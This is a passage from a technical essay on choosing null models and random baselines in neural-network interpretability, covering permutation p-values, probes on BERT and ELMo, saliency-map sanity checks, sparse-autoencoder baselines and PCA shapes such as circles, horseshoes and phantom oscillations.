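The 1 in the numerator counts the trained network itself. If training made no difference to the score, the trained network would be equally likely to have any rank among the B + 1 networks. It would rank first with probability 1/(B + 1), so a smaller p-value would be unjustified.

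Leaving out the 1 produces too many false findings, as Phipson and Smyth (2010) show in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*. With 20 null results and a threshold of 0.05, the shortened formula gives a false finding 2 times in 21, or 9.5 per cent of the time. In their genetics example, which tests 30,000 genes with 1,000 random shuffles, about 30 genes would get a p-value of exactly zero even if none had any effect. Those genes would remain significant after any correction for multiple comparisons, since zero is below every threshold.

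| B | Smallest possible p | Random networks that may match the trained one at p ≤ 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | the test can't succeed |
| 19 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.048 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.0099 | up to 4 |
| 999 | 0.001 | up to 49 |

Hiding a real plot among 19 fakes is the same test with B = 19. *Gumbel based p-value approximations for spatial scan statistics* explains that values of B such as 19, 99 and 999 make the false-positive rate exactly 5 per cent, because 0.05 × (B + 1) is then a whole number.

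Twenty random networks are enough for a valid test, but the trained network must beat all of them to pass. If it is better than 97 per cent of all possible random networks, it beats all 20 with probability 0.97²⁰, or about 0.54, so the test would miss the difference nearly half the time. With 100 random networks, the trained network can pass even if up to four do at least as well, and its chance of passing rises to about 0.82.

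Testing each of 12 layers separately requires more random networks. The Bonferroni threshold is then 0.05/12, or about 0.0042, and 100 random networks can't give a p-value that low. The analyst can either use at least 239 random networks or run a single test that compares the trained network's best layer with the best layer of each random network.

A low p-value doesn't imply a big difference, either. If 100 random networks all score between 77 and 79 per cent, a trained one at 80 per cent gets p = 0.0099 for an improvement of about two points. The size of the improvement belongs in the paper next to the p-value.

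### BERT against a hundred random copies

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies this test to probes on BERT. For sentiment, the experimenters took 1,000 sentences from IMDb film reviews, averaged the activations over each sentence's tokens, and trained a linear probe at every layer. They used ten-fold cross-validation, training the probe on nine tenths of the sentences, testing it on the rest, and rotating until every sentence had been used for testing. They repeated this with 100 randomly reinitialized copies of BERT.

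All of BERT's trained layers beat guessing by a wide margin. None was statistically distinguishable from the random copies.

The experiment doesn't rule out that BERT learned something about sentiment. Its advantage over the random copies rose clearly in the later layers, which suggests a real effect that the test was too weak to confirm. Each probe had 768 weights to set from 900 sentences, so it probably made many errors of its own, and these could have hidden a modest difference. The experiment does show that accuracy above chance, even far above it, is not evidence of learning here.

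In the second experiment, the probes labelled single words by part of speech, such as noun or verb, in 500 sentences from CoNLL-2003, a standard collection of annotated text. Accuracy was highest in BERT's middle layers, as earlier researchers had found. Only those layers did significantly better than the random copies, and their advantage over the copies was much smaller than their advantage over a simple baseline.

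The other layers still contain information about parts of speech. Most words have a usual part of speech, so a probe that can identify the word can get most answers right by memorizing the usual part of speech for each one. Random embeddings are enough to identify words, and random layers pass that information on, partly because each layer adds to its input rather than replacing it. A probe on a random network is therefore something like a dictionary. It will do well on "the" and "dog" and badly on "book", which can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence.

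Comparing BERT with an untrained network subtracts what such a dictionary can do and leaves what BERT's training added. This is right for a claim about learning, but it understates what someone could read from the activations, because it removes information that the activations contain.

### Control tasks for probes

Memorization can also be measured directly. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, kept the trained network and randomized the task:

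1. Give every word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech tags at random, with common tags more likely. "Dog" might become a preposition.
2. Use that tag wherever the word occurs.
3. Train the same kind of probe on these false tags.
4. Subtract its accuracy from the accuracy on the real tags. The difference is the probe's *selectivity*.

Knowing grammar cannot help predict that "dog" is tagged as a preposition, so the probe has to memorize the tag. Ordinary label shuffling would not detect this memorization, because it gives "dog" a different tag each time and leaves nothing to memorize.

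Hewitt and Liang tried several probes on the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The probe with 1,000 hidden units scores highest on the real tags, by a tenth of a point. But it can also learn almost any set of meaningless tags, so we learn little about ELMo from its 97.3 per cent accuracy. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units barely reduced accuracy and made the probe much more selective. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, is a popular way to restrain probes, but it didn't reliably help.

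Selectivity can also support a finding that an untrained network seems to refute. A linear probe on ELMo's second layer got 96.6 per cent of the real tags right, and the same kind of probe got 96.3 per cent on an untrained network that used ELMo's trained embeddings. Those scores alone would suggest that the second layer had learned almost nothing. With random tags, however, the probe scored about 65 per cent on the second layer and 76 per cent on the untrained network. Words were harder to identify from the second layer, yet the probe did just as well on real parts of speech, so Hewitt and Liang infer that the probe was relying on something the layer had learned. Comparing scores alone is seriously limited because two networks can get the same score for different reasons.

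The amount of data used to train the probe matters for the same reason. Hewitt and Liang describe a 2018 experiment by Zhang and Bowman in which probes identified parts of speech almost as well from untrained networks as from trained ones. When the probes were given fewer examples, the trained networks did clearly better. A probe trained on few examples is tested on many words it hasn't seen. If a new word is a noun, its trained embedding may resemble those of nouns the probe has already seen, which a random embedding would not.

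Control tasks can mislead, because low selectivity may be due to the activations as much as to the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that works by prompting a language model. It got 74.48 per cent of the random tags right, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. By that measure it was the least selective probe in the paper, but another experiment there had pointed to the opposite conclusion. The paper questions the assumption that only the probe can be responsible for success on random tags. This doubt seems justified, since each random tag depends only on the word, and the control task is therefore easier when the word is easy to read from the activations.

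A control task should test for the shortcut the analyst suspects, which need not be memorizing words. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether an activation from a model's written reasoning would recover the right answer when patched into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning recovered it more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control gave all activations at a position the same random label. Another shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position. All 50 main probes beat this second control, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

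### What happened with saliency maps

The check became well known through image networks. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) examined methods that highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a network's decision. The simplest method uses the gradient, which measures how much the score for "bird", for example, would change if a pixel changed slightly. Guided BackProp also works backwards through the network but discards negative values, which gives cleaner pictures.

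Adebayo and colleagues replaced a network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back, and redrew the maps at each stage. In a separate test, they trained networks on shuffled labels. The gradient maps changed a great deal in both tests. Guided BackProp's maps stayed almost the same even when every weight was random. They also looked a lot like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without using a network. Any method that traces edges would draw the outline of a bird, so the outline doesn't prove that the network recognized the bird, though a person who sees it may think it does.

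Some methods multiply the gradient by the image itself, so bright shapes remain visible in the map whatever the weights are. For example, multiplying a row of pixels (0, 0, 9, 8, 0) by a random gradient (0.4, −1.1, 0.7, −0.5, 0.9) gives (0, 0, 6.3, −4.0, 0), which is nonzero only where the pixels are bright. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, recommend drawing such maps with and without the multiplication. In their tests, the effect was strong for images but not for a BERT sentiment model. For text, the method adds up the values across each word's embedding, and positive and negative values largely cancel.

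Later critics agreed that an explanation of a network should depend on the network, but they disputed whether failing this test shows that a method's explanations are independent of the network.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, blamed the choice of images. Each picture in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, contains only a digit, so a good map for a random network might highlight the digit just as a good map for a trained network does. They therefore made pictures with two objects, such as an espresso next to a baboon, and trained a network to name the one from a particular group. Guided BackProp, which had failed the original test, passed this one by highlighting both objects for the random network and only the espresso for the trained one.

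The result also depends on how similarity is measured. In the row of pixels above, random weights leave the shape in place but scramble the plus and minus signs. Adebayo and colleagues found that some maps still resembled the originals when the comparison ignored signs, but their correlation with the originals fell to about zero when it included them. So the same method can pass or fail depending on whether signs are included, a choice that looks like a plotting detail.

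Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found a worse problem with SSIM, a common score for how alike two images are. Two maps of pure noise have an SSIM close to zero, which counts as an excellent result in this test, so a method that returned only noise would look highly sensitive to the network's weights.

They also argued that a correct map should sometimes stay similar after randomization. If the analyst randomizes only the top layers, the lower ones still respond strongly to the same parts of the image. When activations of 5 and 1 feed into a unit with random weights, the larger one still contributes more about 87 per cent of the time. In networks with connections that skip over layers, randomizing one layer may barely change the output, in which case an accurate explanation should barely change either.

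Binder and colleagues conclude that the test can show whether randomization affects a method, but can't rank the methods that pass. Guided BackProp did better than the plain gradient when they covered the regions each method highlighted and measured how far the network's prediction fell. They admit this measure is imperfect too, since covering parts of an image makes it look unnatural.

### Too weak and too strict

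I. J. Good's null model for Bode's law was too easy to beat, and Bradley Efron's already contained most of the pattern. Both mistakes are possible with networks. In the version of the film-review example where the trained network scored 93 per cent and the random one 78, suppose that random layers on top of trained embeddings score 90:

| Compared with | Score | Advantage of the trained network | What the advantage supports |
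|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% | 43 points | The activations separate positive from negative reviews |
| All weights random | 78% | 15 points | Training helped |
| Random layers, trained embeddings | 90% | 3 points | The layers add something to the embeddings |

All three figures are correct. If an analyst reports the 43 points as evidence that the network learned about sentiment, the null is too weak, because 28 of those points need no learning. Reporting only the 3 points for the same claim is too strict, because training also produced the embeddings.

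Comparison with a random network can also be too strict a test when the architecture itself makes a pattern possible. Adebayo and colleagues mention image networks that start from random weights and learn to remove noise from a picture by training on that picture alone. Much of this ability comes from how the layers fit together. A pattern that appears in a random network may therefore be real and useful, but it reflects the network's design rather than what it learned. This distinction is also part of the dispute over SAEs, which find plausible-looking latents in random transformers.

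### Choosing a comparison

A good rule is to write down the claim, remove from the network only what the claim credits it with, and leave everything else in place. Some common cases are:

| Claim | Compare with | What could still explain a success |
|---|---|---|
| "These activations contain information about sentiment" | Shuffled labels | Different words in positive and negative texts |
| "This probe reads grammar, not just words" | A control task | Some other shortcut that the control left out |
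| "Training gave the network this representation" | At least 20 fully random copies, preferably 100 | Better embeddings, with no help from the layers |
| "The layers work this out from context" | Random layers with trained embeddings | Some related property that the layers compute |
| "This neuron stands for anger" | Rotated activations | Something that usually accompanies anger |
| "The pattern arrived with the new ability" | Checkpoints from before and after | Something else learned at the same time |

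When two comparisons both seem reasonable, running both and reporting both differences usually takes little extra effort. It also helps to try the comparison first on something the network has certainly learned. If the network doesn't beat the null model even there, the null model is too strict or there are too few texts, and a failure on the claim being investigated would mean very little.

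## A disputed case: the features found by sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are among the most widely used tools in mechanistic interpretability, but researchers disagree about how well they do against random baselines. In some experiments, SAEs scored about as well on a network with random weights as on a trained one. In others, they scored much better on the trained network. Much of the disagreement arises because teams randomized different things and used different scores.

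### How SAEs learn and how researchers score them

An SAE has two parts. The encoder calculates how active each latent is:

z = f(Wh + b)

Here h is the network's activation, W and b are the encoder's weights, and f turns negative numbers into zero. The decoder then adds up the directions of the active latents to give ĥ, the reconstruction of h. In the basic design, training adjusts both parts to make this loss as small as possible:

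loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + …)

The first term of the loss is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty on activity. If λ is 0.1, a latent with an activity of 2 adds 0.2 to the loss, so using it lowers the total only if it reduces the reconstruction error by more than 0.2. The TopK design has no activity penalty. It keeps the k most active latents on each token and sets the rest to zero.

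Researchers usually judge a trained SAE by these scores:

| Score | What it measures | Score of a useless SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 1 minus the reconstruction error as a share of the activations' variance | 0 |
| Auto-interpretability | One language model labels a latent, and another predicts from the label where it is active | 0.5 |
| Sparse probing | How well the one latent most associated with a concept classifies new texts | 0.5 |
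| Causal editing | Whether changing latents changes one fact and leaves related facts alone | about 0.5 |

In an editing test, the researcher replaces some latent values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". The model should then place Paris in Japan but still complete "People in Paris speak" with "French". The score is the average of how often the edit changes the country and how often it preserves the language, so an edit that does nothing gets about half.

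### SAEs on networks with random weights

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They compared four variants of each model and a noise control:

| Version | Layers | Embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | trained | trained |
| Step 0 | random, as they were before training | random, as they were before training |
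| Re-randomized | random, with the trained weights' mean and variance | random in the same way |
| Re-randomized except embeddings | random, with the trained weights' mean and variance | trained |
| Noise control | trained | new random numbers every time a token occurs |

In the noise control, "dog" has a different embedding each time it appears, so no latent can respond to it consistently.

Heap and colleagues sampled 100 latents from each SAE and used the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 to write and test labels for them. In many settings, the trained and random networks had similar scores. For the largest model, their curves overlapped, while the noise control scored near chance. The random versions of the smallest model scored relatively low, so the scores separated trained from random networks more clearly at that size.

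The main test was fuzzing, but Heap and colleagues found much the same with a test that has no marked tokens, where the scorer only judges which texts activate the latent. So the shortcuts that Chen found in fuzzing don't seem to explain the result.

The individual latents were less alike than the averages. In one random version of the largest model, a latent was most active on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". The language model labelled it as responding to nouns for people or entities that possess something or have authority over it. Someone who read only the label might think this network, which had learned nothing, had a concept of ownership.

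To measure how closely latents were tied to single words, Heap and colleagues calculated the entropy of each latent's activity over tokens:

entropy = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the share of the activity that falls on a given token. A latent that responds only to "Stark" has an entropy of 0. With 90 per cent of its activity on one token and 10 per cent on another, the entropy would be 0.47, and with equal activity on 16 tokens it would be 4.

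In the trained networks, entropy rose from the early layers to the later ones. In the random networks, it tended to be lower and didn't rise in this way, and the latents that responded to more tokens generally had worse labels. Only the trained network had latents that responded to many tokens and still fitted their labels. High entropy isn't enough by itself, because the noise control's latents were also active on many tokens but followed no pattern that a label could describe.

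Random networks can produce latents that are easy to label because the text already has a suitable structure. Suppose an embedding is a sum of a few directions out of many, written h = Dz, where most of the z's are zero. If a random layer multiplies it by a matrix R, the result is

Rh = (RD)z

The directions have changed from D to RD, but the same few z's are active, so an SAE can still find them. Real layers do more than multiply, and in toy experiments by Heap and colleagues, random layers seemed to make some data even sparser. Heap and colleagues leave open whether preserving the existing sparsity or adding to it matters more.

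### SAEs with random parts

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained network and randomized parts of the SAE instead. They first tested ordinary SAEs on synthetic data built from known directions. Each activation had 100 numbers and was the sum of about 20 directions from a list of 3,200. The most common directions appeared in about one activation in 16, and the rarest in about one in 300,000.

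All four SAE designs reached about 71 per cent explained variance, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true directions, while TopK recovered 43 per cent. Part of the reason is that the most common 9 per cent of directions account for about 59 per cent of all activity, so an SAE can reconstruct the data fairly well without finding the rest.

But differences in how common the directions are can't be the whole reason. When every direction was equally common, a design called BatchTopK still explained about 67 per cent of the variance while recovering only 3 of the 3,200 directions. TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of them. Evidently, many different dictionaries can give a decent reconstruction, so a good reconstruction score isn't enough to show that a dictionary is the right one.

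Korznikov and colleagues argue that more realistic data would only make recovery harder, because their synthetic data left out correlations between features. But the synthetic problem could be harder in one respect, because random directions overlap much more in its 100 dimensions than in the 2,304 of Gemma-2-2B, the language model they studied next.

For the real model, they built three baselines:

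- **Frozen decoder:** the latents' directions are random and never change, but the encoder learns when to activate them.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the directions start out random and can move only slightly, keeping a cosine of at least 0.8 with where they started. (The cosine is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.)
- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder's weights are random and never change, while the activation thresholds and the decoder learn.

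The headline results are that the baselines scored 0.87 against 0.90 for a fully trained SAE on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. However, these figures don't all belong to the same baseline. For BatchTopK at layer 12, the averages over three runs were:

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
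| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The frozen decoder nearly matches the trained SAE on probing, but on editing it does not do much better than a useless edit. The soft-frozen decoder does well on editing and worse on probing. Choosing the best of the three baselines for each score makes the baselines look stronger than any one of them is.

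The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than its name suggests. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its random starting point can have a learned component of 0.6, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, so its cosine with a concept's direction can reach about 0.6. The best match among 73,728 purely random directions, one for each latent in these SAEs, would typically have a cosine of only about 0.09. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that a soft-frozen direction has almost no chance of reaching a cosine of 0.8 with a given concept's direction, but a latent may not need to be that close to be useful. They also tried a stricter limit of 0.95, which allows a learned component of only 0.31. Much of the performance remained, with editing scores falling to 0.68 and probing scores to 0.64.

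The frozen encoder is the best test of whether a latent's activity has to be learned. About 30 per cent of its latents scored above 0.7 for interpretability. That is surprisingly many for random activation patterns, but the latents were still far less interpretable than the trained SAE's, which averaged 0.90.

Korznikov and colleagues compared fully trained SAEs with several baselines across two models and two designs, making 30 comparisons for each score. The fully trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons for explained variance, 21 for probing and 20 for editing. Because each SAE had only three runs, finding no significant difference is weak evidence that two SAEs are equally good.

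The tests are also noisy. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) repeatedly scored one fixed SAE for the same layer of Gemma-2-2B. If two SAEs are each scored once, the difference in this probing score would have to exceed 0.035 to be reliable. The gap between the trained SAE and the frozen decoder was 0.029, which is below that threshold. Using 113 datasets instead of 5 lowers the threshold to 0.004, so that version of the test would be a much better way to compare the two.

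Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of the scores, not a rejection of SAEs, which seems right. A good baseline score suggests that an SAE can score well without having learned its directions. It doesn't suggest that the network learned nothing, because all of the baselines also read a trained network. Other researchers are already using the check. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), for example, includes 18 runs with frozen decoders alongside 90 ordinary ones.

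### Tests that separate trained from random networks

*SAEBench* also compares SAEs on a trained Pythia-1B with SAEs on the same model before training. Probes that read the networks' activations directly, without an SAE, were 94 per cent accurate on the trained network and 84 per cent on the untrained one. The SAEs on the trained network did significantly better at sparse probing, while those on the untrained network did about as well as single numbers from the activations, or worse. Interpretability scores were only slightly higher for the trained network, which fits what Heap and colleagues found.

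However, SAEs on the random network scored higher than those on the trained network on one metric, Targeted Probe Perturbation. This metric removes the latents most relevant to one class, such as dentists, and checks whether a probe for that class loses more accuracy than probes for other classes. *SAEBench* warns that probes on the random network start from a lower accuracy, so the comparison may be misleading.

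Chanin gives another reason to discount it. This score fell as SAEs trained, and at its standard setting its correlation with how well SAEs recovered known directions in synthetic data was −0.03. But the same audit weakens some of the evidence for SAEs. Spurious Correlation Removal, which favoured the trained network in *SAEBench*, ranked a perfect dictionary below 11 of 35 imperfect ones. Sparse probing did better, with correlations of 0.48 to 0.87 on the concepts the SAEs could be expected to cover, so its result deserves the most weight.

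Heap and colleagues also discuss two older experiments in which trained networks clearly did better than random ones. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues found that interpretability scores distinguished trained single-layer transformers from random ones. In 2024, Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs extracted far more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from ones with random weights.

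Heap and colleagues suggest that language differs from chess because most words are rare and already have a meaning, so a latent that detects one word is easy to label. A useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, can be common, and it depends on where several pieces stand, so a single move isn't enough to identify it. Comparisons with random networks are likely to be most informative for concepts like this, which the network has to compute from several parts of the input.

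### Two SAEs trained on the same data

Even on the same trained network, an SAE's latents depend partly on its random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs with 131,000 latents on part of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random seed that sets those weights. Only 30 per cent of the latents were shared between seeds. A blog post by EleutherAI, Paulo and Belrose's research group, reports that another pair of SAEs shared about 53 per cent and that smaller SAEs overlap more.

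Many of the unshared latents in the EleutherAI post were still interpretable. One SAE might have a latent for complaints about endings, for example, while another has separate latents for rushed endings and predictable ones. Both SAEs could describe the same activations well. Two SAEs may also divide a curved structure, such as a circle of months, in different places. An analyst with only one SAE could easily mistake its division for the network's own.

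A more stable design is not necessarily more correct, however. TopK recovered the synthetic directions best, yet Paulo and Belrose found it less stable across seeds than the older design that penalizes activity. Still, the latents that different SAEs share seem to matter more than the rest. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) estimates how likely each latent is to reappear in another SAE, and finds that the stable ones carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction.

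Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested whether matching latents also do the same thing. The experiment used two image networks, DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li removed a latent, separately removed its closest match from another SAE, and compared the two changes in the network's output:

error = ‖second change − first change‖² / ‖first change‖²

A pair passed if the error was at most 0.25. The pass rates in three settings were 12, 41 and 70 per cent of 2,560 pairs. When the second SAE had a frozen random decoder, none of 3,200 pairs passed in any setting.

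This looks like the clear separation that the other scores failed to give, but a random decoder could hardly have passed. At the layer where Li removes the latents, the error is

1 + r² − 2rcρ

where c is the cosine between the two directions, ρ measures how well the latents' activity matches across tokens, and r is the ratio of their strengths. Even with the best possible r, this equals 1 − (cρ)², so a pair needs cρ of at least 0.87 to pass. Random directions almost never line up that closely with learned ones. The formula applies before the later layers run, but it predicted the final result for all but 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting.

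Li's experiment is therefore better evidence about individual latents than about SAEs in general. A latent that passes is probably not an accident of one SAE's starting weights. But it still might not come from the network's training, since two SAEs on a random network might both find "Stark". Li did not test SAEs on a random network.

### From an average score to a single latent

A high average interpretability score is evidence that many of an SAE's labels help predict where its latents are active. But the average can hide low scores for some latents. If 80 of 100 latents detect single words and score 0.95, and the other 20 track broader ideas and score 0.60, the average is 0.88. A latent for deception, if there is one, would probably be among the 20 with lower scores.

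Suppose an analyst wants to claim that latent 4,071 represents disappointing endings. The analyst would first check how its activity is divided among tokens. If 95 per cent falls on "ending", the evidence supports a label like "the word 'ending'". The analyst can then test the latent on reviews that complain about the last ten minutes without using that word, and on sentences about the ending of a war. A latent for disappointing endings should be active on the reviews but not on the sentences about war.

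Before crediting a latent to the network's training, the analyst should repeat the search on an SAE trained on a copy of the network with random weights, then test the best latent from that search on the same difficult texts. The analyst can also use knockoffs to test whether the original latent adds information that the other latents lack, provided the knockoff method's assumptions hold.

The next check is to look for the latent in SAEs trained with other seeds. A match should pass the removal test as well as have a similar direction, since in one of Li's settings 208 of 512 pairs with similar directions and encoder weights failed that test. Depending on the setting, only 8, 33 or 58 per cent of the sampled latents passed with their matches in all four other SAEs. If latent 4,071 has no counterpart in the other SAEs, it may still carry real information about endings, but the analyst has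 little reason to treat it as one of the network's own units. It may be better to make the claim about a group of latents, or about a direction found with a probe.

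## Rule out shapes that the data or the plotting method produce

Some of the best-known patterns in neural networks are shapes made by many activations together. In several language models, for example, the activations for the twelve months lie roughly on a circle, in calendar order. An untrained network starts with an unrelated list of random numbers for each month and has no such circle, so the circle passes the comparison with random weights. This does not show that the network calculates dates by moving around the circle, because a circle will appear in almost any data in which nearby months are more alike than distant ones. The usual plotting method also bends straight lines into curves.

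### Why twelve months form a circle

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which data vary most, and analysts often use the first two as the axes of a plot. For the twelve months, it works like this:

1. Subtract the average activation from each month's activation.
2. For every pair of months, multiply the two activations number by number and add up the results. This gives a 12 × 12 table of similarities.
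3. Find the table's eigenvectors. An eigenvector is a list of twelve numbers that comes back as a multiple of itself when you multiply it by the table. The multiple is its eigenvalue.
4. Take the two eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, multiply each by the square root of its eigenvalue, and use the results as coordinates.

The plot depends only on the similarities, so two networks that work in completely different ways will produce the same plot if their similarity tables are the same.

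Suppose the similarity of two months is 6 minus the number of months between them, going the shorter way round the calendar. January's row of the table, from January to December, is then

6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5

February's row is the same list shifted one place to the right, with the last number moved to the front. Mathematicians call a table built like this *circulant*.

Now take the wave cos(30° × j), which completes one cycle as j runs through the twelve months. If C(d) is the similarity of months that are d places apart, multiplying month i's row by this wave gives

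Σ C(d) cos(30°(i + d)) = cos(30°i) × Σ C(d) cos(30°d) − sin(30°i) × Σ C(d) sin(30°d)

The last sum is zero because the month d places ahead cancels the month d places behind. That leaves the original wave times a constant, so the wave is an eigenvector. The sine wave is also an eigenvector, with the same constant. Month i therefore has coordinates proportional to cos(30°i) and sin(30°i), which place the months evenly around a circle in calendar order.

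Faster waves are also eigenvectors. Subtracting the average removes the constant part of the table, and the rest of the variance is divided like this:

| Cycles per year | Eigenvalue | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.93 (sine and cosine) | 83% |
| 2 | 0 | 0% |
| 3 | 2.00 (sine and cosine) | 11% |
| 4 | 0 | 0% |
| 5 | 1.07 (sine and cosine) | 6% |
| 6 | 0 | 0% |

The months appear in calendar order because the slowest wave has the largest eigenvalue, as it usually does when similarity falls smoothly with distance. If the wave with five cycles had the largest eigenvalue, the plot would still be a circle, but January and February would be 150 degrees apart.

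This calculation does not involve a neural network or any ability to add months. *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems* (2024) derives much the same result for models of physical systems, such as magnets, in which every position is equivalent. PCA also amounts to measuring the strengths of waves in those systems.

### Why a line becomes a horseshoe

Ages and historical years have a first and a last item, so they don't form a loop. Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008), in *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*, worked out what happens when similarity falls with distance along a line. They studied multidimensional scaling, a close relative of PCA that starts from a table of distances. For items spaced evenly on a line of length 1, with similarity proportional to e^(−distance), the first two components are approximately

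sin(3.67x) and cos(6.39x)

where x is the position measured from the middle. From one end of the line to the other, the first component goes through 0.58 of a cycle and the second through 1.02. The plot of a half wave against a full wave is a horseshoe, with the middle of the line at the top and the two ends at the bottom.

The bend arises because e^(−distance) levels off, so items that are far apart all look about equally different, which a straight line can't reproduce. In the plot, the two ends are only about 1.2 times as far from each other as from the middle, although on the line they are twice as far. If the table contained the exact distances along the line, the method would produce a straight line.

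Diaconis and his co-authors compared 401 members of the US House of Representatives by how often each pair disagreed across 669 votes in 2005. The plot showed two horseshoes, one for each party. The order of members along them broadly matched independent ratings of how liberal each member was, so the order was real even though the bend carried no information about politics. But two Republicans with the same liberal rating were 125 places apart, because they took the liberal side on different votes among the 20 used for the ratings.

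### Waves in maps of human genes

Geneticists faced this problem on a much larger scale. From the late 1970s, Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and colleagues used PCA to summarise how common different gene variants were in populations across a continent, then coloured a map by each component. In Europe, the map of the first component showed a gradient from the Near East towards the north-west. They interpreted this gradient as the trace of early farmers spreading into Europe, and they read slopes and waves in other maps as further migrations.

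In 2008 John Novembre and Matthew Stephens simulated populations on a grid. Neighbouring populations exchanged a few migrants at a steady rate, and no group ever expanded. PCA still produced a slope in one direction, then a second slope at right angles, then saddles and mounds. These shapes are the two-dimensional versions of the half wave and the full wave, and they looked a lot like the published maps.

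The simulation required only that people who live near each other be more closely related, which geneticists call isolation by distance. *A Genealogical Interpretation of Principal Components Analysis* (McVean, 2009) shows why the maps can't distinguish the two histories. Each sample's position follows from the average time since each pair of samples last shared an ancestor, so any two histories with the same average times give the same plot.

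Even when a migration did take place, the gradient can run in a different direction. According to *Simulation of Molecular Data under Diverse Evolutionary Scenarios*, Olivier François and colleagues later simulated farmers expanding across Europe and found that the gradient was often perpendicular to the direction of travel. The farmers carried variants that happened to be common at the front of the expansion into newly settled areas, where they became common too. This created differences between one side of the front and the other.

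Ancient DNA has since confirmed that farmers from the Near East moved into Europe in large numbers. Cavalli-Sforza's conclusion was broadly right, but the maps were poor evidence for it.

A significance test would not have exposed the mistake. *Population Structure and Eigenanalysis* (Patterson, Price and Reich, 2006) presents tests of whether genetic components reflect more than noise. Isolation by distance is more than noise, so it passes such tests with enough data. A better approach is to include the ordinary explanation in the null model. In *Correcting Principal Component Maps for Effects of Spatial Autocorrelation*, Frichot, Schoville and colleagues (2012) did this by modelling the similarity between neighbouring places and correcting for it before interpreting the maps.

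### Phantom oscillations and random walks

In 2023 the neuroscientist Maxwell Shinn gave the name *phantom oscillations* to waves that PCA finds in data that do not oscillate. One cause is smoothness, as in the gene maps. Another is a small shift in time. Suppose every recording from a brain contains a single bump of activity, f(t), but the bump comes slightly earlier or later each time. For a small shift s,

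f(t + s) ≈ f(t) + s × f′(t)

The recordings therefore differ mainly by multiples of f′(t), the slope of the bump. The slope is positive on the way up and negative on the way down, so the first component looks like one cycle of a wave. In *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, a commentary on Shinn's paper, Dyer and Kording (2023) point out that PCA finds the directions with the most variance, which need not match the most intuitive explanation.

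Splitting the data in two doesn't reveal that the waves are artifacts, because both halves are equally smooth and the same waves appear in each. Shinn found that ordinary cross-validation fails to detect such artifacts.

The order of the waves can still help distinguish real ones from phantoms. Phantom oscillations appear at several frequencies, one for each component, and the slower ones explain more variance. *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024) uses this to defend a pattern in a network that had learned to predict properties of atomic nuclei. The first two components of the network's embeddings for the number of protons separated even numbers from odd ones. Alternating between even and odd is the fastest wave that whole numbers allow, so smoothness alone would have put it in the last component. Physicists also have an independent reason to expect this pattern, because protons in a nucleus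 tend to pair up.

Plots of training can mislead in the same way. Researchers sometimes save a network's weights at many points during training and use PCA to draw the path. Joseph Antognini and Jascha Sohl-Dickstein showed in 2018 what this gives for a random walk, in which every step is in a random direction. With many dimensions and a long walk, component k is a wave with k/2 cycles, and its share of the variance is

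6 / (π²k²)

That is 61 per cent for the first component and 15 per cent for the second. If t runs from 0 to 1 over the walk, the two components are proportional to cos(πt) and cos(2πt). Since cos(2πt) = 2cos²(πt) − 1, the path is a parabola. A plot of it seems to show a network that headed one way and then turned round, and the plot does capture 76 per cent of the variance. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein found that the paths of real image networks during training looked similar.

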